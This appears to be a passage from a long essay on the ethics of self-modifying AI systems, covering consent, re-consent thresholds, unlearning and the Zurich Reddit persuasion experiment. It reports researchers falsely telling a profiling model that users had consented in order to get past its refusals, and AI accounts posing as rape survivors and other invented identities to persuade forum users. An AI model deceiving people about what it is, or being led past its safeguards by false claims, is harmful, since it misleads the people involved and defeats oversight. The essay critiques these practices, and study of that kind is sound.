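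Concern about consent explains part of this. None of the scenarios mentioned consent, and people would get a policy they had not agreed to whatever the director decided. Yet 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Dislike of randomization explains less. In one version, patients at a walk-in clinic got drug A or drug B depending on which doctor was free, so chance decided their treatment even without an experiment. The effect shrank by only about 30%.

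*Critical Condition* (2019), by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reports six studies that support the opposite conclusion. Participants judged either corporate policies or experiments that tested those policies. When every policy in an experiment was acceptable, participants accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception and unequal outcomes and was run without consent. When one policy was unacceptable, they objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy itself.

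In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) also argued that Meyer's group had made the wrong comparison. They imagined an experiment that serves people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert but 60% will object to the experiment, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments. They argued that the fair comparison is between the experiment and the policy each person likes less. Meyer's group could not make that comparison directly with its 2019 data, because each participant had rated only one option.

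So they estimated it by asking 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine settings, measuring how closely the two ratings correlated, and using that correlation to pair up the original ratings. The experiments then averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared. In the remaining two settings, the hospital checklist and a doctor choosing between blood pressure drugs, they objected to the stories themselves. For example, only the experimental version had a hospital director who knew of two ways to save lives and withheld one from some patients for no stated reason.

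Meyer's group rejected this account of their analysis but ran the test the critics wanted. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate and rank all three options.

| Setting | Average rating of the experiment | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
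|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.33 | 3.63 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.47 | 3.86 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.17 | 3.65 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 | 34% | 49% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.62 | 3.31 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five settings, participants on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. Almost a quarter of all participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Two of these four results come from the hospital and drug stories, and the critics' complaints about those stories still apply. The other two come from settings the critics had preferred, so they are fairly good evidence that some people dislike experiments as such. However, over a third of participants ranked the experiment best.

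All of these scenarios compare two policies that a person chose and could describe, so they offer little guidance on how people would feel about a system that generates its own versions.

### The case for treating medical learning as research

Medicine has long tried to separate research from ordinary practice. The *Belmont Report* describes practice as intervention designed solely to improve an individual patient's wellbeing, and research as activity that tests a hypothesis and contributes to generalizable knowledge. Metcalf and Crawford (2017), in *The emerging ethics divide*, argue that this distinction does not transfer cleanly from biomedicine to data science. Adaptive systems make the distinction hard to apply even within medicine.

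Hatherley and Sparrow, who warned about copies of a system drifting apart, took up this problem in 2024 with two colleagues, Oakley and Bain. Most of the debate about adaptive medical AI had concerned the "update problem", which is how a regulator can approve a device that will later change. The four asked whether the learning that follows approval is itself medical research. Their main argument has four steps:

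1. When developers first train a medical AI system on patients' data, they are doing research.
2. Learning after deployment is essentially the same process with newer data.
3. The patients who supply the new data gain little from it, because in most cases a locked copy would treat them equally well. The benefit goes to later patients.
4. The learning therefore aims at generalizable knowledge, so it is research and those patients are its subjects.

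The first step is open to challenge. The *Belmont Report* lists theories, principles and statements of relationships as examples of generalizable knowledge, and a list of weights doesn't look like any of these. The four reply that a learning system contains knowledge about the world, even if people can't easily read it. That seems right, but both the *Belmont Report* and the Common Rule define research by what an activity is designed to do, and a manufacturer can say that it only wants a better device. The third step is harder for a manufacturer to dispute because it depends on who benefits, not on the manufacturer's stated aims.

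The four also worry about how learning affects relationships. Doctors should put the patient in front of them first, but a manufacturer whose product improves with use wants more people to use it. The manufacturer might promote the system for patients who don't need it, especially those with rare conditions, whose data are valuable. It might also exclude patients whose data would make the system worse. Patients may have to undergo extra tests to supply data, and the system may learn something false. Even a real improvement can lead to errors if doctors don't adjust how much they trust the system.

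They make an exception for learning that serves only the person it comes from. For example, an implant might learn over the years to better predict one patient's epileptic seizures, which would be ordinary care. The exception no longer applies when the manufacturer uses what the implant learned to improve other people's implants, including through federated learning. In the wellbeing chatbot, a private memory of one user's preferences would qualify for the exception, but the instruction file that every user's ratings help to rewrite would not.

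If the argument is right, adaptive systems need approval from a review board and probably patients' consent, though a board might waive or simplify consent where the risk is low. Shared learning creates a further problem for patients whom the common version serves less well. They would be taking on the risks of research that is likely to worsen care for people like them, which the four think is very hard to justify. Using separate copies instead also has a drawback, because the copies would become increasingly different from one another.

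The four consider giving up continuous learning or limiting it to single patients, and they call an exemption from research rules unprincipled. They also suggest letting only some devices learn. A manufacturer with 1,000 devices in use might let 50 learn, treat that as research with full protections, and later pass the results to the other 950.

Classifying the learning as research would not by itself require an ethics board to review it. A company that paid for its own wellbeing chatbot would still not have to seek review, just as Facebook did not have to for its experiment.

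### Other ways to classify the learning

The main rival view comes from the idea of a learning health system, in which hospitals gather knowledge as part of routine care. Ruth Faden and colleagues proposed in 2013 that oversight of such learning should depend on its risks and benefits, whether or not it is called research. Under their proposal, the same chatbot would no longer get a full review in one setting and none in another. Sparrow and colleagues reply that risk is not the only reason for review, because patients are also being enlisted in somebody else's project. In practice, outside reviewers would assess a risky adaptive system under either view. The two views differ over low-risk learning, which would require consent or a waiver if it counted as research.

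Hospitals might instead classify the learning as quality improvement, the use of data to make immediate changes in a particular place. The checklist comparison in Meyer's first study is a typical example, and such projects often don't need review by an ethics board. The four accept that this label is more plausible when a system learns from one hospital's patients to serve that hospital. But unlike a checklist poster, an adaptive system can change after it is installed, so it can learn a false association and apply it to the next patient.

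Surgical innovation is a weaker comparison. Surgeons can often try new techniques outside a research protocol, partly because a proper trial might require sham operations on some patients. A company can compare an adaptive system with a locked copy without subjecting users to anything like a sham operation.

Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, suggests supervising an adaptive system much as senior physicians supervise doctors in training. He notes that people and machines are both fallible, biased and constantly adapting. Mitchell (2024) summarizes the proposal for the hospital in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*.

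Medical training is a good challenge to the third step of the argument. Young doctors learn by treating patients and apply what they learn to later patients, yet nobody sends their training to a research ethics board. But supervision protects patients less well when the learner is an AI system. A supervisor can question a trainee about a decision and usually has some idea of what the trainee can do, but a system that has retrained overnight may have lost an old skill without any outward sign. One senior physician also can't watch a system that is advising thousands of patients at once.

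The evidence used to approve a device may not cover its learning at all. *When Learning Is Continuous* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, discusses IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In 2018 it became the first AI diagnostic system the FDA authorized to work without a clinician interpreting the result. Its developers locked the software before the trial, so the trial tested a fixed version and left the system's ability to learn largely untested. The chapter concludes that research continues after such devices enter clinical use and that they need more responsive regulation.

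Weiss's proposal was one of several commentaries that the *American Journal of Bioethics* published in October 2024. Another, *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024), has the subtitle "Does the Cure Fit the Disease?" For a system that changes every night, research review is only a partial cure. A board can require consent, limit who takes part and stop manufacturers from recruiting patients merely for their data. But the description it approves may soon be out of date, and Sparrow and the other three concede that their proposal leaves the update problem unsolved.

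Letting the chatbot learn from only some users would reduce that problem for most of them. The company could invite 10,000 of its million customers to use the version that rewrites itself, and give the other 990,000 a fixed version that changes only after reviewers have tested the replacement. However, volunteers might be less distressed than other customers, so a chatbot that had learned from them could serve people in crisis badly. The 10,000 would also still get a new version every morning, and the company would have to ask for their consent in January without knowing what the chatbot would be like in March.

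## Consent to a system that will change

A consent form signed in January may still cover conversations with the wellbeing chatbot in March, depending on what valid consent requires and exactly what the participants agreed to.

### What consent requires

Consent is valid only if participants are informed, understand what they are told, are not pressured and are free to leave. The Common Rule sets out detailed requirements in section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), and a chatbot that rewrites itself makes all of them harder to meet.

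Investigators must give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to participate. In January, the team can describe the current chatbot, but nobody can describe what it will have become by March. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that the manufacturer of an adaptive medical system may be unable to state the specific risks of a particular version. They limit this worry to systems that deliver treatment, such as surgical robots, because doctors don't usually tell patients which software informed their advice. The worry also applies to the chatbot, because participants deal with it directly.

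The regulation requires investigators, where appropriate, to tell participants that a procedure may involve risks that are currently unforeseeable. Investigators must also promise to pass on significant new findings that may affect a participant's willingness to continue.

Neither provision fits the chatbot well. Some of its risks, such as growing flattery and lost skills, are foreseeable even if nobody can predict the wording that will cause them. The team should list these and keep the statement about unforeseeable risks for real surprises. The provision on new findings depends on testing. If nobody tests the March version, the team has nothing to report to participants, however much the chatbot has changed.

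The University of Washington's 2025 guidance covers research that its medical school leads and that enrolls the university's patients or uses their data. Researchers must state whether the AI is static or adaptive, that its outputs may change as models are updated, and whether a person will check those outputs before they influence decisions. The guidance defines a static system as one with fixed rules and predictable performance, and an adaptive system as one that learns and evolves in real time. A chatbot whose developers retrain it once a month fits neither definition. The label "adaptive" also leaves out how often the system changes and who checks the changes. Participants would learn more from two plain sentences: "The chatbot rewrites its own instructions every night. No person reads the new instructions before you use them."

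Participants also have to understand what they read. The regulation requires a short summary of key information at the start of the form, organized to help people see why they might or might not want to take part. Wong and Hsu (2026), in *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials*, suggest comprehension surveys, with more training if over 20% of people don't understand. A useful survey question about the chatbot would be whether the same message could get a different kind of reply next month. The team could also show people two replies to the same message, one from the first week of a pilot study and one from the last.

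Consent is easiest to keep free from pressure before the study starts, when nobody is attached to the chatbot yet. Even then, it depends on who is asking. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a 2026 paper on systems that monitor and adjust a user's mental state, presumes that consent is compromised when an employer or school collects it. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so a participant can't consent for a partner whose secrets they tell the chatbot.

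### Behavior, range or procedure

A consent form can ask people to agree to one specific behavior of the system, a range of behaviors, or a procedure for changing the system's behavior. The table shows how each form might be worded in the chatbot study.

| What the participant agrees to | Possible wording | Which versions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A described behavior | "The chatbot teaches breathing exercises, talks you through a bad day and refers you to a counselor if you sound desperate." | Those that still behave this way |
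| A stated range | "Its style may change. It will never advise you on medication, and in tests it will mention the counselor within three replies in more than 90% of crisis conversations." | Any version inside the limits |
| A procedure | "Every night, software rewrites the instructions using participants' ratings and tests the result. If the new version fails, you keep the old one. A psychologist reads the changes every Friday." | Any version that the procedure lets through |

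Agreement to a described behavior is the easiest kind of consent to understand, and it suits a locked system. In the chatbot study, that consent would start to lapse once the chatbot mentioned the counselor later than the participant expected.

A consent form that states a range of permitted changes leaves room for the system to learn, but someone has to think of the right limits in advance. If the form limited only changes to tone and crisis referrals, the chatbot could still give itself a lasting memory, as some agents did in the *Hyperagents* experiments. Most participants would probably want to know that it had started keeping information about them.

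If participants agree to a procedure for handling changes to the system, no one has to predict the changes. But participants then depend entirely on how good the procedure is, and whether such agreement counts as consent is disputed. The closest precedent is the long debate over consent to biobank research.

### The biobank precedent

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data for research that nobody has planned yet. Asking every donor about every new study became impractical as biobanks grew, so many now use broad consent. Donors agree once, after learning what kind of research the biobank supports and how it makes decisions. According to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, a 2025 article, an ethics board then usually checks that each new use falls within that consent. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* calls this consent to governance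 rather than directly to research.

The philosophical defense concerns what a person needs to know. The critics Caulfield and Árnason had argued that consent is valid only if it rests on specific information. *Ethics and biobanks*, a 2008 article, replies that this begs the question of which information is appropriate. If many studies carry essentially the same risks and benefits, general information about all of them may be enough for a decision. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* adds that the main danger to a donor is that private information will leak or be misused, which depends mostly on how the biobank is run. A donor who understands how it is run therefore understands most of the risk.

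The same reasoning makes a good case for procedural consent to the chatbot. Few participants could judge their risk by reading a new set of instructions, since even experts have trouble predicting how instructions will affect replies. Their safety depends more on what the nightly test covers, who reads the results and how quickly the team can restore an old version. Participants would learn more about what to expect in March from a form that explains these things than from an accurate description of the January chatbot. Such a form is also more honest, because the team can keep promises about its procedure but not about behavior it doesn't control.

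Researchers can also ask participants for consent again after they have given broad consent. *‘It is an entrustment’*, an article on biobanks in sub-Saharan Africa, lists dynamic consent among the alternatives, with donors using a personal digital interface to decide case by case. Participants in a chatbot study could use a similar interface to choose a weekly summary of changes, or to stay on a fixed version while others try the new ones. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* proposes similar arrangements for learning systems. Users would agree to a class of interventions and could opt out of particular kinds of data collection. They would be told about material updates, and could delete their personal model or reset it to the population average. Operators would ask for consent again at set intervals.

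### Why it might be a blank check

Critics of broad consent say that convenience for researchers doesn't justify weaker consent, and that donors' values can change after they sign. Both objections apply to the chatbot, as do others that don't apply to biobanks.

The chatbot talks to its participants every day, whereas a stored blood sample does nothing to its donor. A change in the chatbot can therefore alter the risk that matters most to someone in distress. The argument in *Ethics and biobanks* depends on risks being much the same from one study to the next, and nobody can assume that version 1 and version 60 of the chatbot carry similar risks. In American law, the Common Rule similarly allows broad consent only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable data and biological samples. The chatbot team could use broad consent to let other researchers study the conversations later, but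 it needs ordinary consent for the conversations themselves.

A committee also reviews each new use of a biobank's samples before it happens. For the chatbot, software would run a test at night and a psychologist would read the changes up to a week later. If a biobank released samples to researchers every night and told its committee on Friday, most people would say it had moved from broad consent to blanket consent, which puts no restrictions on future use.

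Broad consent and blanket consent are easy to confuse in practice. In *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, a 2022 interview study of Malaysian biobanking, all the informants said that biobanks there used broad consent, but what they described was closer to blanket consent. The study was small and covered only one country, but if people who work with broad consent can lose track of its limits, researchers can hardly expect participants in a chatbot study to notice when a consent procedure no longer limits anything.

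The objection is strongest when a system can change the procedure participants agreed to. A participant might consent to nightly rewriting on the understanding that a crisis test screens every version. If the system can also rewrite the test, that safeguard may later be weakened or removed.

Procedural consent seems valid to me only under conditions that the biobank comparison helps to identify.

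The critics are right unless the study meets three conditions. The system must have no way to alter its own tests or limits, the consent form must state a range that no version of the system may leave, and the team must tell participants about important changes in time for them to withdraw. The regulation also forbids any consent form from asking participants to give up legal rights or release the investigators from liability for negligence.

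### When to ask again

Re-consent means asking participants again whether they wish to continue. *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, explains that the term doesn't appear in the Common Rule. The committee found that the rule sets no threshold for how significant new information must be and prescribes no method for passing it on. It advised boards to consider whether a reasonable person would think the information important, and to choose the method that burdens participants least. A team can repeat the whole consent process, add a page to the original form, or tell participants in person and document it. Some changes need no announcement, such as raising the upper age limit for new participants from 60 to 70.

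Nightly updates make a threshold necessary. They produce 84 versions over the first 12 weeks. A ten-minute consent conversation for each version would take each participant 14 hours and the team 2,800 hours for all 200 people. Participants would soon agree without listening, so the extra requests would probably make their consent worse.

International rules offer some help in defining a threshold, but their definitions depend on somebody already knowing what a change will do. SACHRP quotes guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which require renewed consent after a "substantive change" in a study's conditions or procedures. It also cites the EU's regulation on drug trials, which defines a substantial modification as one likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the data's reliability.

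Wong and Hsu, who work at a hospital in Taipei, propose more specific rules for AI. They would require re-consent after a material change to the algorithm, after monitoring detects bias against a group of participants, or before a team uses data in ways the original consent didn't cover. They also propose numerical triggers for review, such as a drop in accuracy of more than 10% from the baseline. Any change to the model or its training data that the board has not approved in advance would suspend enrollment and go to the full board within seven days. This rule would stop enrollment in the chatbot study on the first night unless the board had already approved a plan for the chatbot's updates.

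Their proposal is conceptual, and they say it still needs testing. In their worked example, a speech therapy trial with 100 children, the problems were improperly signed consent forms and inconsistent screening. The example therefore shows how a board might respond to human mistakes, but gives little evidence of how the triggers would work with a changing algorithm.

A starting threshold for the chatbot study could be that a change is material if a reasonable participant who knew about it might decide to leave. Researchers should compare the current version of the system with the one the participant last agreed to. The next table gives a draft rule based on this definition.

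| Change since the participant last agreed | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A new function or use of data, such as a lasting memory | Repeats the consent process before the participant meets the change |
| A change to the tests, the limits or the people who check them | Repeats the consent process |
| A crisis test score of 90% or lower, twice in a row | Restores an earlier version, tells participants what happened and asks whether they wish to continue |
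| A noticeable change of style inside the stated range | Describes it in a weekly message |
| New wording with no measurable effect | Records it in the version log |

Comparing each version only with the previous night's would miss slow drift. Suppose the January version mentions the counselor in time in 95% of crisis conversations, and the rate falls by 0.3 percentage points every night. No single night's drop would look alarming, but the rate would fall below 90% on night 17 and reach about 70% by night 84.

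The second test in the draft rule reduces false alarms caused by chance. If the true rate stays at 95% and each version is tested on 200 simulated crisis conversations, it will score 90% or lower by chance on about 0.27% of nights. Over 84 nights, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. Requiring a second failure on 200 new conversations reduces that chance to under 0.1%. However, a real decline may take a few more nights to confirm, so a cautious team would restore the earlier version after the first failure and contact participants after the second.

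The 90% limit is a judgment, and a board might reasonably set it higher for people at greater risk. A rule based on measurements will also miss anything that nobody measures. Asking participants to re-consent every four weeks would partly make up for this, because they can mention changes the tests missed. This would add two conversations with each participant over the 12 weeks and take about 67 hours of the team's time.

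Participants who refuse a change must also have a real alternative. The simplest is to leave the study, but someone who relies on the chatbot may accept a change they dislike to avoid losing access. The team could instead let participants stay on the version they last agreed to, if the team saved that version and the supplier still offers the underlying model.

### Data that the system has already learned from

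American rules don't guarantee that participants who leave a study can take their data with them, though they may reasonably expect to. Under HHS's 2010 guidance on withdrawal, researchers must stop interacting with the person and stop collecting identifiable information about them, but may keep the data they already have and analyze it as the approved protocol describes. Researchers can choose to honor a request to destroy the data, except in FDA-regulated trials, where, as NIH notes, data collected before the withdrawal must stay in the study database.

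Participants can also stop using the chatbot and still agree to follow-up interviews. HHS recommends asking about this option in clinical trials, and it would be especially valuable here because people who leave after a bad experience could tell the team what the ratings did not capture.

The guidance concerns records that researchers keep and analyze, but a self-modifying system also acts on what it has learned. If a participant withdraws on day 50, the team can delete their conversations and personal memory file, but their ratings have already influenced 49 nights of shared instructions. If the system retrains its model, their conversations have also affected the weights.

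Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Position* (2026) objects to loose uses of the term and defines it strictly. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one trained from the start on all the original data except the part to be forgotten. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different models.

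A weaker standard allows a small difference. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the model retrained without F. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one than under the other.

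Exact unlearning is computationally infeasible for large language models, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). One method, SISA, divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model so that developers need to redo only some of the training, but even this takes too much computation at that scale. Approximate methods take less computation but are hard to verify, because a model that seems to have lost some information may still produce it in response to a carefully chosen prompt. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, concludes that the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods remain poorly understood. A filter that stops the chatbot from mentioning a former participant may still be useful, but it isn't unlearning by the strict definition, because the data still influences the model.

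Even perfectly retraining the chatbot without a participant's records would not remove all of that person's influence. Their ratings on Monday change the chatbot's instructions for the other 199 people on Tuesday, which changes what those people write and how they rate it. The other participants' data therefore reflect the first person's ratings, and a chatbot rebuilt from those data would differ from the one that would have existed if that person had never joined.

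The regulation requires investigators, where appropriate, to explain the consequences of withdrawing, and the University of Washington wants them to describe the limits on removing data from a model. The consent form could read: "If you leave, we will delete your conversations, but we cannot remove what the chatbot has already learned from them."

The team can also reduce how much it has to admit to participants. It could wait two weeks before letting the chatbot learn from a conversation, to give people time to change their minds. It could also ask for separate permission to learn from someone's conversations, so that people can use the chatbot without teaching it. Both measures would slow the learning or make it less representative, but that seems justified because participants can't reverse their choice once the chatbot has learned from their conversations.

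### When the chatbot affects the wish to stay

The freedom to leave a study protects participants only if their wish to stay is reasonably their own. A drug can make people want to continue by making them feel better. A chatbot can also influence them through conversation, and one that learns from ratings may get better at making them attached to it.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied how people come to see a new chatbot. They surveyed 303 users of AI companions, such as Replika, about the companions they already had. In a second study, 110 of them chatted with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks and rated it after each session. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge.

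That is quick for one conversation a week with a plain chatbot. But everyone in the study already used an AI companion, so people who have never used one may respond differently. The result is also about how participants perceived the chatbot, and someone can feel close to a chatbot and still stop using it.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what people want next. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Among the 944 people in the analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

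Most of the gap comes from the group assigned to a person, so it is weaker evidence of the AI's influence than it appears. About 68% of the people assigned to an AI had already chosen one before the five-minute conversation, and that share rose by only two or three points. Among those assigned to a person, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% after five minutes with a sympathetic stranger.

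Shi and colleagues ran a longer trial with OpenAI that provides better evidence about the chatbot study. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, participants reported whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human. Overall, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, though the change depended on the topic.

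| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because participants were randomly assigned topics, the comparison is fairly good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. But the final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Those who disliked talking to ChatGPT may have been more likely to drop out, which would make the shift look larger than it was. Participants also only reported their preferences. Nobody tracked whom they later turned to for support or asked them to decide whether to stay in a study.

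The most worrying result for a self-modifying chatbot is that people whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer an AI afterwards, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation increase in validation. If participants also rate validating replies more highly, nightly rewriting could push the chatbot toward more validation, the behavior associated with preferring an AI. No one has tested this whole sequence, and the correlation might arise because people who already like confiding in an AI draw more validation from it.

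A participant may want to continue because the chatbot helps, just as patients grow attached to good therapists, so wanting to continue is not in itself a sign of bad consent. But attachment makes continued participation weaker evidence of consent. SACHRP accepts that when people keep attending visits after receiving new information, this may in some cases signify continuing consent. In the chatbot study, daily use could equally show that the chatbot has become good at keeping people.

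A team member, rather than the chatbot, should ask participants whether they wish to continue, and the chatbot should have no part in conversations about leaving. The team should exclude time spent and retention from the signals that guide the nightly rewriting. It can also ask participants in January what would make them want to stop, such as seeing less of their friends, and read their answers back to them at each re-consent. The team should give those who leave the name of a counselor or another source of support, so that they don't have to choose between a chatbot they have doubts about and no help at all.

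## The Zurich persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum to measure how well AI can change people's minds. Forum members who argued with the accounts took them for people, whereas participants in the wellbeing study would know they were talking to a chatbot. An ethics committee had reviewed the researchers' plan in April 2024, but the experiment seems to have differed from that plan.

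The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion, invites others to argue against it, and awards a "delta" (∆) to any reply that makes them reconsider. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content.

### From post to reply

The researchers, who asked to stay anonymous, described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that they wrote while the experiment was still running. Each new post went through six steps:

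1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, screened out posts that called for knowledge of anything after December 2023, when the training data of at least one of the models ended.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to a generic, personalized or community-aligned condition, balancing the groups by topic and by how hard the posts were to read.
3. In the personalized condition only, a language model read up to 100 of the poster's most recent posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
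4. Language models drafted 16 replies. In the generic and personalized conditions these were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a version of GPT-4o that it had trained on comments that won deltas before the experiment.
5. A model acting as judge compared the drafts in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one remained.
6. A researcher checked the reply for harmful or unethical content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours, most often about 15 minutes.

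The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, think the researchers wrote this to get around the models' safety restrictions. It is hard to see another purpose. If they are right, the team expected a model to refuse to profile people without their consent, and falsely claimed to have that consent to prevent a refusal.

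### How persuasive the replies were

When the researchers wrote the abstract, their accounts had commented on 1,061 posts. They excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, using the post and a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
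| AI trained on the forum's winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies clearly did better than the human comments, but this comparison is less reliable than the one among the three AI conditions. The researchers randomly assigned posts to those conditions, whereas the human rate comes from users who chose to comment. Each AI reply was also the best of 16 drafts and usually arrived early, although the researchers reported that their findings held after they controlled for timing.

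Losing more than half the posts is a bigger problem, because people may be less likely to delete a discussion that changed their mind. But even if none of the 583 missing posts had led to a delta, the combined rate for the three conditions would have been about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. It's less clear how well a delta measures persuasion, because it records what someone conceded in public during an argument, and the abstract reports no later check on whether the change of opinion lasted.

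Profiling, the most invasive part of the experiment, made almost no measurable difference. Replies earned deltas 18.0% of the time with a profile and 16.8% without. If each group had about 160 posts, the gap is about two deltas. Nobody could have known this in advance, but a committee could have asked the team to test generic replies first and then justify profiling people.

The researchers also reported that forum users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and concluded that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. Reddit's detection systems did better than the users, and Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts that Alpert and Adams count. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment.

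Published totals differ because they cover different things at different times. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of 7.7%. That is about half the average rate in the abstract, possibly because the total includes comments on posts that later disappeared. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed a public archive of 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 discussions. The archive covers many more posts than the abstract, probably because the accounts kept posting after the researchers wrote the abstract. The archive may also lack comments that Reddit had already removed.

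### What human review let through

The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure none was harmful. There were about 15 comments a day, so they had time to read each one carefully. Yet 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the accounts claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. The Decoder describes one account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

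Jaidka and Ahmed found that invented identities were common. They used a language model to label every comment in the archive for identity claims, appeals to authority and common reasoning errors.

| What the comment did | Share of the 1,532 comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
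| Referred to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Used vivid cases as evidence of how common something is | 43.8% |
| Claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of abuse | 42.9% |

Language models don't have professions or childhoods, so by this count the accounts made false claims about who they were in 657 comments. The two researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

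Some of their other findings are less secure. They defined references to the other person's identity as references to that person's own characteristics, but their examples include mentions of teenagers and American tourists in general. The 46.1% therefore probably overstates how often the AI used personal details against someone. They also name confirmation bias among the most prevalent errors of reasoning, although they counted it in only 24.4% of comments, behind four other errors. They based their claim that the AI argued quite differently from people on earlier studies of human comments, and they acknowledge that a comparison within the same discussions is still needed. The archive doesn't record which condition produced which comment, so nobody can use it to tell whether profiling led to more invented identities.

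Human review may have stopped worse comments, but the abstract doesn't give the number of rejected drafts. The review did not stop the deception, probably because the reviewers were looking for harmful content. The survivor's story was fairly measured in tone, and a reviewer could easily have found nothing dangerous in it, even though no survivor had written it. A simple rule that no reply may claim an identity would have blocked all 657 comments, if the reviewers had applied it.

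A member of the research team read each reply before any forum member could, so there was effectively no review lag. But prompt review isn't enough if the reviewers apply the wrong test. The team also needed the comments to be persuasive, which gave its reviewers a reason not to look for a stricter test.

### What the ethics committee saw

In April 2024 the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received a proposal for four studies. According to Research Live, the studies would investigate whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that only one involved AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's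 rules.

This advice addressed the central problem, and following it would have prevented the experiment in the form it took. But the university told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding. The reason seems to be how Swiss law divides up research. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants, explains that research on diseases or on the structure and function of the human body must go to a cantonal ethics committee under the country's Human Research Act. Research on political persuasion is neither, so the study went to the faculty's own committee, which had no power to make the researchers follow its advice.

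In *META* (2025), a post by the CMV Mod Team, the forum's moderators wrote that the researchers had then switched from the "values based arguments" that the committee authorized to personalized and fine-tuned ones, without consulting the committee first. Alpert and Adams repeat this as fact, but Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) says it is unclear whether the researchers changed their approach because of the committee's opinion or for other reasons. The project's stated subject fits the moderators' account, but only the original application could settle the question.

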